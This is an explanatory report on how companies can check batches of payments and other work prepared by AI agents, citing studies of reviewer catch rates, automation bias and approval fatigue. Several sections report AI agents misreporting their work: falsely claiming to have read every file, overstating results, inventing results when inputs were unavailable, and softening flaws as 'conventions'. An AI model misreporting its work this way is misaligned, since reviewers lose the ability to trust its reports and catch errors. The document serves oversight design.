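The agent's invoice list was useless for comparison because the agent had used it to prepare the batch. The accounts system's list of unpaid invoices would be better. If the ledger marks last month's two invoices as paid, that list contains 1,998 invoices, and even a count shows that the batch has two payments too many. The count doesn't identify the extra payments, but it gives the company a reason to stop the batch.

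A reconciliation check can also miss an error if the agent chose the records for the comparison. The agent might export genuine entries from the accounts system but filter them by the wrong date, so that the list contains the same mistake as the batch. The checking program therefore needs its own access to the source records and its own rules for selecting them. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong advises setting batch totals close to when the company creates or receives the source documents. For supplier payments, the software that receives invoices could count and total them on arrival, before the agent reads any.

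The figures at the end of a US payment file do not meet this standard if the sender's software calculates them from the finished file. The bank can use them to detect lines lost in transmission, but they will match the file even if the batch was wrong from the start.

Letting the agent choose the evidence for each line creates a similar problem. Tumpati and colleagues found that when Gemini 3 Flash entered the right accounts and amount, it still cited the wrong supporting documents 52% of the time. Stronger instructions about citations reduced that rate by only 1.4 percentage points, while removing the irrelevant documents reduced it by 26.4. If a payment agent attaches the wrong invoice to a payment and the program compares only those two, the result is weak evidence of whether the payment is correct. The program should look up the invoice from the order and supplier records, then report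 any disagreement with the agent's choice.

A program should also calculate the totals for the batch itself. In four of the six models that Tumpati and colleagues tested, the balance sheet the model reported was correct 26 to 41 percentage points less often than the one a program calculated from the same model's entries. DeepSeek Chat's own balance sheets were exactly right 6.7% of the time, while its entries produced the right one 47.3% of the time. GPT-5 had almost no gap. Newer models still make many accounting mistakes. In Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp*, the top-ranked model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the experts' criteria on a typical attempt. Ordinary software can easily add up 2,000 amounts, so there's little reason to rely on the agent's total.

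### Errors that pass every match

A match shows that two records agree, but both can be false. If a warehouse employee helps a supplier by recording a delivery that never arrived, the order, delivery record and invoice will all agree. In the invented batch, false records for the two missing deliveries would reduce the errors caught from ten to eight. A fraudulent account number in the supplier file is worse, because payments to the fraudster will pass the check and any payment to the real account will be flagged.

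Finding a false record requires evidence from outside the records. Someone can count the stock, ask the department that ordered the goods or phone the supplier. Nobody can do this for all 2,000 payments every week, so the company has to choose which records to test.

Other errors concern judgement, and no source record contains the right answer. If a machine arrives on time but stops working the next day, the three-way match passes, though the company might reasonably withhold payment until the supplier repairs it. A consultant may also deliver a report that nobody considers worth the price. A program can route such payments to the person who ordered the work only if that person has recorded a dispute, because otherwise it has nothing to compare the payment with.

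Omissions are easy to overlook because a missing payment has no line for anyone to inspect. Suppose another 30 invoices fell due this week, but the agent misread their dates and left them out of both the batch and its invoice list. The batch and the list would still agree. Every payment in the batch could pass all four matches, because each match starts with a line in the batch. To find the missing payments, the program has to start from the accounts system and check that every invoice due has a payment.

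Records can agree with each other and still be incomplete. In the FinBalance experiments, Grok-4.3's reported balance sheets matched its entries more closely than most of the other models' did, but Tumpati and colleagues found that it had submitted only 40% of the expected entries.

A check that starts from the accounts system will miss an invoice that never reached it, perhaps because it is still in an employee's inbox. To find such invoices, the company can compare its ledger with suppliers' statements of what they believe it owes. It can also keep a list of goods received without an invoice and review it regularly. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong describes a similar list of unfinished items, called a tickler file, used to catch orders that a warehouse has failed to ship.

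### Record changes, commands and messages

A company can check other kinds of batch by comparing the records before and after the changes. Suppose 500 customers have reported a new address and an agent prepares the updates. A program applies them to a copy of the customer database and lists every field that differs from the original. The list contains the 500 new addresses, plus 12 new phone numbers that nobody requested. The reviewer can see the phone numbers even if the agent never mentioned them.

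The program has to compare each new address with the customer's request, because the list of differences does not show whether the address is right. It should also check that each request led to a change, or it will miss customers the agent skipped.

Totals work here too. A database with 12,000 customers should contain 11,980 after a batch that adds 30 and removes 50. Accountants use the term "run-to-run totals" for figures compared before and after a processing step. They are most useful when a batch passes through several steps, because the first disagreement narrows down where the error occurred.

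For system commands, the equivalent is a trial run, which shows what the commands would do without changing the live system. An agent might prepare commands to delete log files more than 90 days old from 300 servers. A trial run lists the files that would be deleted, and a program can check each one's age and location. If one command points to the wrong folder and would delete a customer database, the database appears on the list before anything is deleted. Tumpati and colleagues did a similar trial run when they calculated balance sheets from the models' entries, because the program applied the entries to opening balances without touching real accounts.

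A trial run shows only what a command would do at that moment. If the command deletes files over 90 days old, running it the next day will also delete files that have passed that age since the trial. The company can prevent this by having the reviewer approve the list of files and letting the release program delete only those. A trial run on an isolated copy may also miss effects that depend on the live system's connections, such as an email that might be triggered by changing a customer's status.

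A line-level match can catch some errors in refunds and messages. A program can compare the recipient, order number and refund on each draft with the order records, and flag any refund larger than the original payment. It can also search for customers who have already received a refund. But if a draft promises a replacement by Friday and the item is out of stock, the recipient and refund may both be correct, and someone has to read the message to notice the promise.

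## What does a summary hide from the reviewer?

Suppose the agent prepares the example batch correctly, then prepares a second version with two suppliers' bank details swapped. Both versions contain 2,000 payments worth £3,000,000 in total. If the summary gives only those two figures, it is identical for both versions, so a reviewer cannot use it to tell the correct batch from the faulty one, however carefully they read it.

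A reviewer who rejects 5% of batches with this summary will reject 5% of the correct ones and 5% of the faulty ones, because the summary is the same for both. A stricter reviewer will reject a larger share of the faulty batches, but also an equally large share of the correct ones.

Many faulty batches have the same two summary figures. For example, if a batch has 2,000 lines and each pays a different supplier, there are 2,000 × 1,999 ÷ 2 = 1,999,000 ways to swap the bank details of two lines, and none of them changes either figure.

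The reviewer needs more information, but asking the agent for it may not help. If the agent misread the supplier list, it will probably say the bank details are right, just as it would if they were right.

### The ten errors in five views

How much a reviewer can find depends on which view of the batch the company provides. Here are five for the invented batch:

- **Agent's sentence:** "2,000 approved invoices due this week, £3,000,000 in total, no problems found."
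- **System totals:** the number of payments and their value, calculated by a program.
- **Exception list:** payments over £20,000, payments to bank accounts the company has never used, and invoices that the payment history shows as already paid.
- **Every line:** the supplier, account number, amount and invoice number of all 2,000 payments.
- **Every line with sources:** the same lines beside the supplier file, invoice, payment history and delivery record.

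| Errors | Agent's sentence | System totals | Exception list | Every line | Every line with sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 with swapped bank details | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| 2 with wrong amounts | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| 2 already paid last month | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 for undelivered goods | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Errors the view can reveal | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 10 |

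"Yes" means that the view contains enough information to find the error. The reviewer may still overlook it.

Reading every line would take more than 16 hours and reveal none of the errors, unless the reviewer happened to remember an account number or one of last month's invoices. The exception list is far shorter and reveals more errors, because a program has already compared the lines with the payment history.

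An empty exception list can also falsely reassure the reviewer. It means only that no line broke a written rule, and this company has no rule about deliveries, so the list would not flag a delivery problem. The reviewer should be able to see which rules the program applied, or they may assume it checked for everything.

### Choosing figures that change when something is wrong

A summary can reveal an error only if it contains something that the error changes. A company can therefore start with the errors it fears and work back to the figures it needs. For the invented batch, a program that has matched every line could report four:

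- Account number agrees with the supplier file: 1,996 of 2,000
- Amount agrees with the invoice: 1,998 of 2,000
- Invoice not already paid: 1,998 of 2,000
- Delivery on record: 1,998 of 2,000

These figures would fit on a phone screen. They show that all ten errors exist but not which payments are wrong, so each figure should link to the lines that failed. In practice, those lines would include some correct payments.

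The agent could write the same four figures itself, but the reviewer would then have to trust that it had done the checks. A system-computed summary comes from a program that the agent does not control, so the agent cannot skip a check and report it as complete. However, the program reports only what somebody designed it to report, while an agent-written summary can mention things nobody planned for, such as a quality dispute noted on an invoice.

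It makes sense for a program to supply every figure in the summary and for the agent to add notes about particular lines. The reviewer can check a note by opening the line it describes, but can't check a general assurance such as "no problems found" that way.

Figures the system computes can still be wrong, particularly when the program is missing some data. Reviewers can also ignore correct figures. Both problems occurred at Citigroup in 2022.

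### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading business meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. No AI was involved. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for the dollar value. That created 349 orders worth $444 billion, according to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024).

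The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK's banking supervisor, describes a trader who checked a basket's size in a single field, which normally showed the number of units multiplied by the index price. The price feed was unavailable, so the system used −1 instead of $7,684.40 and displayed −58,000,000. Apart from the minus sign, this was the figure the trader expected for a correct basket, and the trader went ahead. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value, but the trader did not check them.

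A single alert then appeared with 711 warnings, but only 18 lines were visible without scrolling. Sixty-five of the warnings came from hard blocks, which the user cannot override, and 646 from soft blocks, which the user can. The trader overrode all the soft blocks without scrolling through the list.

One of those soft blocks concerned the value of the whole basket, which had exceeded a $100 million limit. The system lacked the market data to calculate that value, so the warning, at the bottom of the list, stated only that the figure could not be found.

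The hard blocks stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion. A final confirmation screen then showed the remaining 291 orders, worth about $196 billion, or roughly 3,400 times the intended amount, and the trader clicked "OK".

Later controls rejected or suspended most of the remaining orders, but the bank still sold $1.4 billion of shares in about 14 minutes. The trader then noticed an unexpected position in a separate risk system and cancelled the order. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

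The field showing −58,000,000 hid the error. The confirmation screen displayed it in plain figures, but the trader approved the basket anyway. By then they had checked the size once and dismissed hundreds of warnings. They had also prepared the basket themselves, so the only person checking the final screen expected to see $58 million.

Both regulators concluded that the most important missing control was a hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and by 2022 its limit was $4 billion. The same limit in London would have cancelled the whole order even if nobody had read the warnings. The bank added it there 11 days after the incident.

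A payments team could copy that control and reject any batch above, say, £5 million. This would stop a misplaced decimal point but none of the ten errors in the invented batch. The missing price feed suggests that when a program cannot calculate a figure in the summary, it should also leave the figure blank and hold the batch, because a substitute number can look like a real one.

Attackers can also exploit a reviewer's reliance on the screen. In the February 2025 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, what the approvers saw on their screens did not match what they signed.

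### What agents leave out of their reports

Most of the evidence on agent-written summaries comes from coding. The software around a coding agent logs each action, so researchers can compare the log with the agent's final report.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares agents' reports with their actions in 5,115 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of real developers' work with coding agents. Half the sessions contained 59 actions or more, while a typical report made four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. When a language model tried to reconstruct from each report which types of action the agent had taken, it scored an average of 0.20, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

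Reports have to leave things out, because a report of every action would be as long as the log. But a report that omits a lot is only a weak warning sign to a reviewer. When developers later changed or removed the agent's code, the share of actions left out of the report was only about 1.6 percentage points higher than in other reports.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the more an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the log, with a correlation of 0.55. Their measure is coarse because most reports contain few claims, and they could not tell why this happens.

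A similar drift would be a problem in the payment batch, where the four payments with swapped bank details departed from the plan. A report that restated the plan would be accurate for the other 1,996 payments, and the reviewer would have no reason to doubt those four.

### Claims that the log contradicts

Agents also make false or unsupported claims about their work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from SWE-chat against the records of the work and found at least one such claim in 162 of them (37%). Of those 162 reports, 62 contained one, 43 contained two and 57 contained three or more. Both studies used SWE-chat, so they are not independent samples of how agents behave.

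Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents had backed down from when users challenged them. In 69% of these claims, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. Such claims often accompanied real work. One agent reported that a new version of a program was "deployed and healthy", but the health check it relied on was for the previous version. Another created four files in a folder that held six and reported a total of 14.

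A payment agent could make the same kinds of mistake. It might report that the duplicate check had passed when the check had run on an earlier draft of the batch. The reviewer would find a passed check in the records and would have to compare dates or versions to discover that it was for the earlier draft.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to batch review. They asked agents built on 12 models to review sets of files, such as a software team's backlog or the code of a billing service, and to report how they had done so. All the files fitted within each model's memory limit. The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent had seen at least one line found only in that file.

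In 774 of the 1,140 runs (68%), the agent left at least one file completely unread. It falsely claimed to have read everything in 53% of those incomplete reviews, did not mention the gap in 27%, and admitted it in 20%. The share of incomplete reviews with a misleading report ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

Smyth and colleagues also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed 77%, but their users at least knew that the remaining files still needed review. For a batch reviewer, a note that the agent could not check 300 delivery records is more useful than a false assurance that it checked all 2,000.

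When the researchers required agents to hand parts of the review to other agents, more reviews were complete, but 83% to 100% of the incomplete reviews still had misleading reports, depending on the model. The researchers caution against applying these rates to all agent work, because they used only five scenarios and designed them to be demanding.

Missing inputs can also lead to false reports. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents that made up results when they could not reach a file or web address they needed, then answered confidently without mentioning the problem. If the delivery database were offline, a payment agent that behaved this way could report every delivery as confirmed.

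Users have run into this outside experiments too. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) records 679 cases in which agents misrepresented what they had done. In one, a user found that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, though it had reported doing so. People seldom write about accurate reports, so these complaints cannot show how common false reports are.

### Why the measured rates differ so much

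Anthropic's figures are far lower. Its *System Card* (September 2026), which describes the testing of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, compares models on a shared set of training tasks. The model's final report contradicted what it had done in 0.59% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1.

An earlier test gave much higher numbers. For its June 2026 system card, Anthropic showed models records of coding work that had clearly gone wrong, for example because tests were failing, and asked for a summary. Earlier Claude models failed to disclose the problems more than half the time, while newer ones did much better. A guide to the card by the company Digital Applied (2026) puts the failure rate at 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4.6% for Claude Fable 5.

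The results are compatible because the researchers counted different things. The 0.18% is a share of all training episodes, including those where nothing went wrong, and Anthropic's detector flagged only clear contradictions. Yang and colleagues counted any report with a single unsupported claim, even a minor one. The 80% from Smyth and colleagues applies only to reviews the agent had failed to finish. For its June test, Anthropic chose records in which another model had already misled the user.

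A reviewer should care most about how accurate an agent's summaries are for faulty batches, since those are the ones the reviewer needs to catch. Suppose an agent describes every correct batch accurately but reports "no problems found" for 80% of the faulty ones. If one batch in 50 is faulty, 98.4% of the agent's summaries will be accurate, but the reviewer will get no warning about four out of five faulty batches. An agent's accurate summaries of correct batches are therefore little evidence that it would report a faulty one.

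Anthropic's comparisons suggest that newer models report failures more honestly, but they do not include a rate of honest reporting for payment work. A company can measure that rate for its own agent by putting known errors into test batches and reading what the agent writes about them.

### How wording can soften a problem

A summary can mention a problem and still make it easy to dismiss. In another of its June tests, Anthropic gave models a small, flawed data analysis program. In one case, two of 42 people had no recorded age, and the program counted them as zero years old. Claude Opus 4.8 corrected the calculation and told the user why. Claude Mythos 5 kept the zeros and called this a "convention", though it also said that the zeros lowered the results and offered to change the convention.

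Both models disclosed the facts, so a test that checked only for disclosure would pass both. But describing something as a convention rather than a mistake suggests that the company has already agreed to it and that nothing needs correcting. In the payment batch, the agent might write that two invoices lack delivery records, "in line with the usual treatment of service suppliers". A busy reviewer could accept that without checking whether these suppliers sell services.

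Audit managers face a similar problem when they review working papers, in which a junior colleague records the tests, evidence and conclusions. If a paper opens with "no exceptions" and then lists the supporting evidence, the manager starts with a conclusion to confirm. Opening with a problem, such as two missing delivery notes, gives the manager a question to investigate instead. For the same reason, a company can design the approval screen to show the program's figures and failed lines first, and the agent's explanation only when the reviewer clicks to see it.

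Specific questions can also bring out what a summary omits. Anthropic tested whether models would disclose that they had seen leaked answers while solving a problem. Even when instructed to report leaks, Mythos 5 left them out of its final summary in about 25% of the episodes where it saw one. When asked directly afterwards, Claude models admitted seeing the leak in the vast majority of cases. The reviewer of a payment batch could likewise ask which lines the agent did not compare with a delivery record. Such questions only bring out things the agent has a record of, so they would not reveal that it had misread a supplier list without noticing.

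### Checking the report against the log

A program can compare an agent's report with its log before the reviewer sees either. Yang and colleagues built one, called FaithDetector, using the model GPT-6 Astra. It checks each claim in the report for supporting evidence in the log and flags those it judges unfaithful. In a test on 2,356 claims, it caught 87% of the unfaithful ones, and 91% of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful. When the same model was given only a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of its flags were correct.

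The improvement came from telling the model what to look for, such as a real test result that belonged to a different version of the work. A finance team could write a similar list for payments, for example asking the checker to confirm that the duplicate check ran on the final batch and that the agent opened a delivery record for every line it described as delivered. Ordinary software could check claims this definite by searching the log, without a language model.

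FaithDetector still missed about one unfaithful claim in eight, and it has been tested only on coding reports. It also checks whether the agent described its work accurately, not whether the work was right. In the invented batch, the agent could truthfully report that it had found an approved invoice for every payment and seen no problems. The log would support both statements, even though ten of the payments were wrong.

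## How often do reviewers catch errors in work prepared by AI?

A reviewer who sees every payment beside its source records still has to notice the ten errors. Four groups of researchers have recently measured how often people notice errors in work prepared by an AI. The share of errors that reviewers caught ranged from about one in seven to two in three, and was well over half in only one test. The participants reviewed web research, computer code, system commands and replies to patients, not payments.

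### Several minutes per item, and about half the errors missed

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a research system whose agent browses the web for the user and logs its steps with screenshots.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in whenever they liked. One task was to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none reached the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway. In a pizza-ordering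 task, the participant believed a log that recorded three items added to the cart, although the cart contained two.

In the second study, the researchers asked participants to judge whether finished answers were correct. Each answer came with the full log and one of three summaries. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A short text explained the answer and linked its statements to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognized wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification.

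Those differences are less certain than they look. Each percentage comes from 23 judgements, and the best and worst designs differ by only six. Each design also had its own set of questions, and the flowchart's may have been harder. Participants' explanations give some reason to believe that the flowchart was worse, because several who accepted wrong answers wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable or logical. A payment agent's process would look equally reasonable on every line, because it read the invoice, looked up the supplier and drafted the payment each time, including for the four payments with swapped bank details.

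The third study tested a new interface that connected the specification to the agent's log. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the old interface for four and the new one for four. Overall accuracy rose from 73% (35 of 48 judgements) with the old interface to 77% (37 of 48) with the new one.

The published averages imply that participants rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from the correct answers, two of which they had wrongly rejected with the old interface. Participants found errors faster with the new interface, taking an average of 230 seconds instead of 271.

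Programmers did no better with code. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) analysed the work of 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each worked on six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, faulty code that failed the automatic tests in two, and code with a silent error that passed the tests in the other two. The researchers had explained beforehand that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

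The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, so the average depends heavily on which errors the researchers chose. The rate also rose with skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If the same is true of payments, a company should choose its reviewer more for knowledge of suppliers and invoices than for familiarity with the agent.

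### Checks that could not reveal the error

Few of the programmers simply accepted the code. In 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent error, they did at least one check beyond the automatic tests. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each review got:

| Stage of the review | Tasks that reached it |
|---|---|
| The agent delivers code with a silent error | 71 |
| The participant does at least one extra check | 65 |
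| A check addresses a specific requirement of the task | 40 |
| A check produces evidence of the error | 35 |
| The participant recognises the error | 30 |
| The participant fixes it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more errors by other routes, which makes 28.

Participants most often missed errors because of what they chose to check. In 23 of the 71 tasks, they did only general checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own work. In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges and subtract any refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not have exposed the error, and neither would testing a cancelled charge, though that was a sensible idea. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed it, because the balance would not have been zero.

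In the browser studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues similarly noticed that people often checked the parts with a clear right answer, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. A payment reviewer could likewise check every amount without comparing any account numbers.

A program can choose which check to run, because a line-level match always compares the account with the supplier file, but it can't interpret the result. In five tasks, participants saw evidence of the error but did not understand what it meant. A reviewer who sees a failed match and assumes that the supplier file must be out of date would make the same mistake.

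The table's last stage, repair, matters less for batches because a reviewer can reject a payment without knowing how to correct it. Counting recognition instead of repair raises the programmers' catch rate slightly, to at least 30 of 71 (42%).

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the silent error and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the error, so the gap does not prove that slower reviewing catches more errors. Participants also spent 62% of their time not typing when they fixed the error, compared with 43% when they missed it. This difference is harder to explain by the time spent on fixes, and would fit with stopping to read and think. A company that judged its reviewers by their clicks or comments could therefore end up rewarding those who miss more errors.

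### Confident reviewers and missed errors

After missing an error, the programmers seldom felt the doubt that might have led them to ask a colleague to look again. In 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they failed to fix a silent error, they rated their confidence that the finished code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average rating was only slightly higher when they did fix the error.

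Halfway through the study, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had performed. Participants then fixed 18 of 35 silent errors, up from 10 of 36 before the feedback. Some of that improvement may come from practice. Average confidence on these tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09, even though many had just learned that work they felt sure of was wrong.

The researchers got more useful answers when they asked people how thoroughly they had checked. The average rating was 4.14 for errors people caught and 3.49 for errors they missed. These ratings were informative mainly when compared with the same person's other ratings, because some people call all their work thorough. A finance manager could learn something from a reviewer who reports checking this week's batch less carefully than usual, but very little from one who reports being confident.

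An approval screen can raise reviewers' confidence without improving their review. In the third browser study, participants who accepted a wrong answer rated their confidence at 3.64 out of 7 on average with the old interface and 4.82 with the new one. Each average covers only 11 judgements, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks beside completed requirements contributed. The marks came from the agent's own log, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as complete also got one.

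A payment screen would have the same fault if it turned the agent's own report of a delivery into a green tick.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists it with two related problems, complacency and anchoring. Complacency means people monitor a system less closely because it usually works. Anchoring means they are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own.

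In a 2025 experiment reported in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before sending it in the simulation. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four drafts that contained errors. One had a mistyped medicine name, one gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccines, and one failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

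In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. On average they missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician dealt with all four. At least 13 physicians missed each error. Five noticed the problem with the child's reply.

Many of the physicians who missed an error had edited the draft. For each faulty draft, between 35% and 45% of physicians sent it unedited, while at least 65% missed the error. At least a fifth therefore edited the draft but left the dangerous error in place. Someone who looked only at the edit history would have counted those as active reviews. In the payment batch, a reviewer might correct a misspelled payment reference but miss that the goods being paid for were never delivered.

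Ninety percent of the physicians found the drafts trustworthy, and 75% considered them safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have become less vigilant because most drafts were sound. This is plausible, but the experiment can't separate it from other explanations. Every physician worked from AI drafts, so we don't know how many of the same problems they would have missed when writing replies from scratch. Some of their misses may have been ordinary diagnostic errors, such as mistaking ketoacidosis for a stomach bug, that a doctor could make without AI. The results also come from 20 volunteers in one hospital system, who were answering invented messages.

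When a reviewer opens a line, the screen can take a simple precaution against anchoring: show the invoice, the delivery record and the supplier's details first, and ask what the company should pay and to which account before showing the agent's line. This would take too long for 2,000 payments but might be practical for 50.

### Approval fatigue

The largest of the four experiments had the lowest catch rate. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which asked their permission before running commands. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these 1,053 commands, or 13.6%.

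Testers did worse as sessions went on, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Mitchell and colleagues use the term approval fatigue for what happens when users approve so many requests that they stop paying close attention to them. A reviewer who goes through the invented batch line by line will have read more than 50 payments by the end of the first of its 40 screens.

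Fatigue may not explain the whole decline. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people at different points, and those who reached the fiftieth prompt may be people who click quickly. The setting was also artificial. Testers might have been more careful because they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, or less careful because they were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed something.

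Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish a low figure. In its post, the company explains why it was replacing most permission prompts with an automated check, which stopped far more of the same commands. The sample is large enough that the figure is unlikely to be due to chance, but Anthropic and its vendor chose the commands and the test environment.

In ordinary use, Claude Code users approve 97% of individual permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Most commands are probably harmless and users are right to approve them, so the high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. A rejected plan does not necessarily contain an error either, since the user may simply prefer another approach. Still, people might read plans more closely, because a plan describes in ordinary language what they are about to get, while the commands in a long session look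 much alike.

Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used a mode that skips permission checks or opted out of further prompts about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. If a company asks for approval too often, its staff may turn the prompts off.

A batch needs only one approval, so it avoids some of this fatigue. But the reviewer still sees hundreds of nearly identical lines in each batch, and a new batch arrives every week. By the twentieth weekly batch without a problem, the reviewer may see no need to open any lines.

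Seeing an error might restore attention, but perhaps only briefly. In the programming study, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors when the previous task had ended in a visible failure. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. That smaller group included only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Over the whole experiment, participants fixed about the same share of silent errors before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%). If attention does fade after one success, a reviewer who finds a duplicate payment on line 300 will be no more alert by line 310 than before finding it.

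### When errors are rare

People miss a larger share of the things they are searching for when those things are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and know it best from visual searches, such as looking for weapons in X-rayed luggage. A searcher who almost never finds anything tends to give up sooner on each item and to need stronger evidence before reporting a problem. Unlike automation bias, this effect doesn't depend on who prepared the work, so it could also affect the review of a batch drafted by a careful clerk.

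Simple arithmetic shows why a sensible person might behave this way. Suppose a reviewer suspects 40% of wrong payments and 5% of correct ones. If half of a batch of 2,000 payments are wrong, the reviewer will suspect 450 payments, of which 400 (89%) will be wrong. In the invented batch, which has ten wrong payments, the same reviewer will suspect about 104, of which only four will be wrong. After investigating 25 suspicious payments and finding one error, most people would start to ignore their suspicions. This would save time, but they would also miss some of the four errors they might have found.

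The experiments used far more errors than a good payment agent would make:

| Study | Items reviewed | Share with an unflagged error | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, second study | Web research answers | 2 in 3 | 39%, 52% or 65%, depending on the summary |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | Web research answers | 1 in 2 | 54% with both interfaces |
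| Dissanayake and colleagues | Computer code | 1 in 3 | 39% fixed |
| Biro and colleagues | Replies to patients | 2 in 9 | About 33% |
| Anthropic | System commands | One per session | 13.6% |

The catch rate generally falls as errors become rarer, as the low-prevalence effect predicts. But the studies differ in almost everything else. The people judging web research had about five minutes per answer, while people answer a permission prompt in seconds. To measure the effect of rarity, researchers would have to give similar reviewers the same task and change only the number of errors.

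One in 200 payments is wrong in the invented batch, so errors are much rarer there than in the first four rows. If rarity does lower the catch rate, a better agent will make its reviewer less effective. Suppose an improved agent makes four errors per batch instead of ten, and the reviewer's catch rate drops from 40% to 20%. The company would then pay an average of 3.2 wrong payments per batch, down from six. It would still be better off, but the reviewer would catch an average of 0.8 errors per batch, down from four, for the same hours of work.

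### Cigna's bulk denials

The American health insurer Cigna had people approving computer-prepared decisions in bulk long before AI agents existed. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". A program checked whether the diagnosis on each claim was one for which Cigna considered the treatment necessary. If it wasn't, the claim went to one of Cigna's doctors to be refused.

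According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, a reviewer would finish the hypothetical batch in 40 minutes. A former Cigna doctor said that refusing 50 claims took ten seconds. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in January and February, which would have left her less than ten seconds per claim even if she had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days.

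One of her refusals concerned a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician. The test had confirmed a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, partly because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

Cigna disputes this account. It told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them, and Cigna (2023) blamed "media misrepresentations" in a July statement. In a longer reply, Cigna says that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. It says the software only matches codes and doesn't use AI. It adds that the check happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care, and that a physician can resubmit a refused claim with a different diagnosis code.

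The catch rate is unknown in both accounts because nobody has published a count of how many refusals were wrong. Appeals would be a poor substitute for that count. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, according to a document ProPublica obtained, and a patient who pays a few hundred dollars without complaint leaves no sign of a mistake. Payment errors are also reported unevenly, since a supplier will probably call about an underpayment but may not report a duplicate payment.

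The 94% figure means that Cigna's doctors were working from an exception list. Such a list should let a reviewer concentrate on the doubtful cases, but it works only if the reviewer investigates them. A payment reviewer who refused every line that failed a match would stop the ten errors but also about 40 correct payments, and would in effect be leaving the decision to the matching program.

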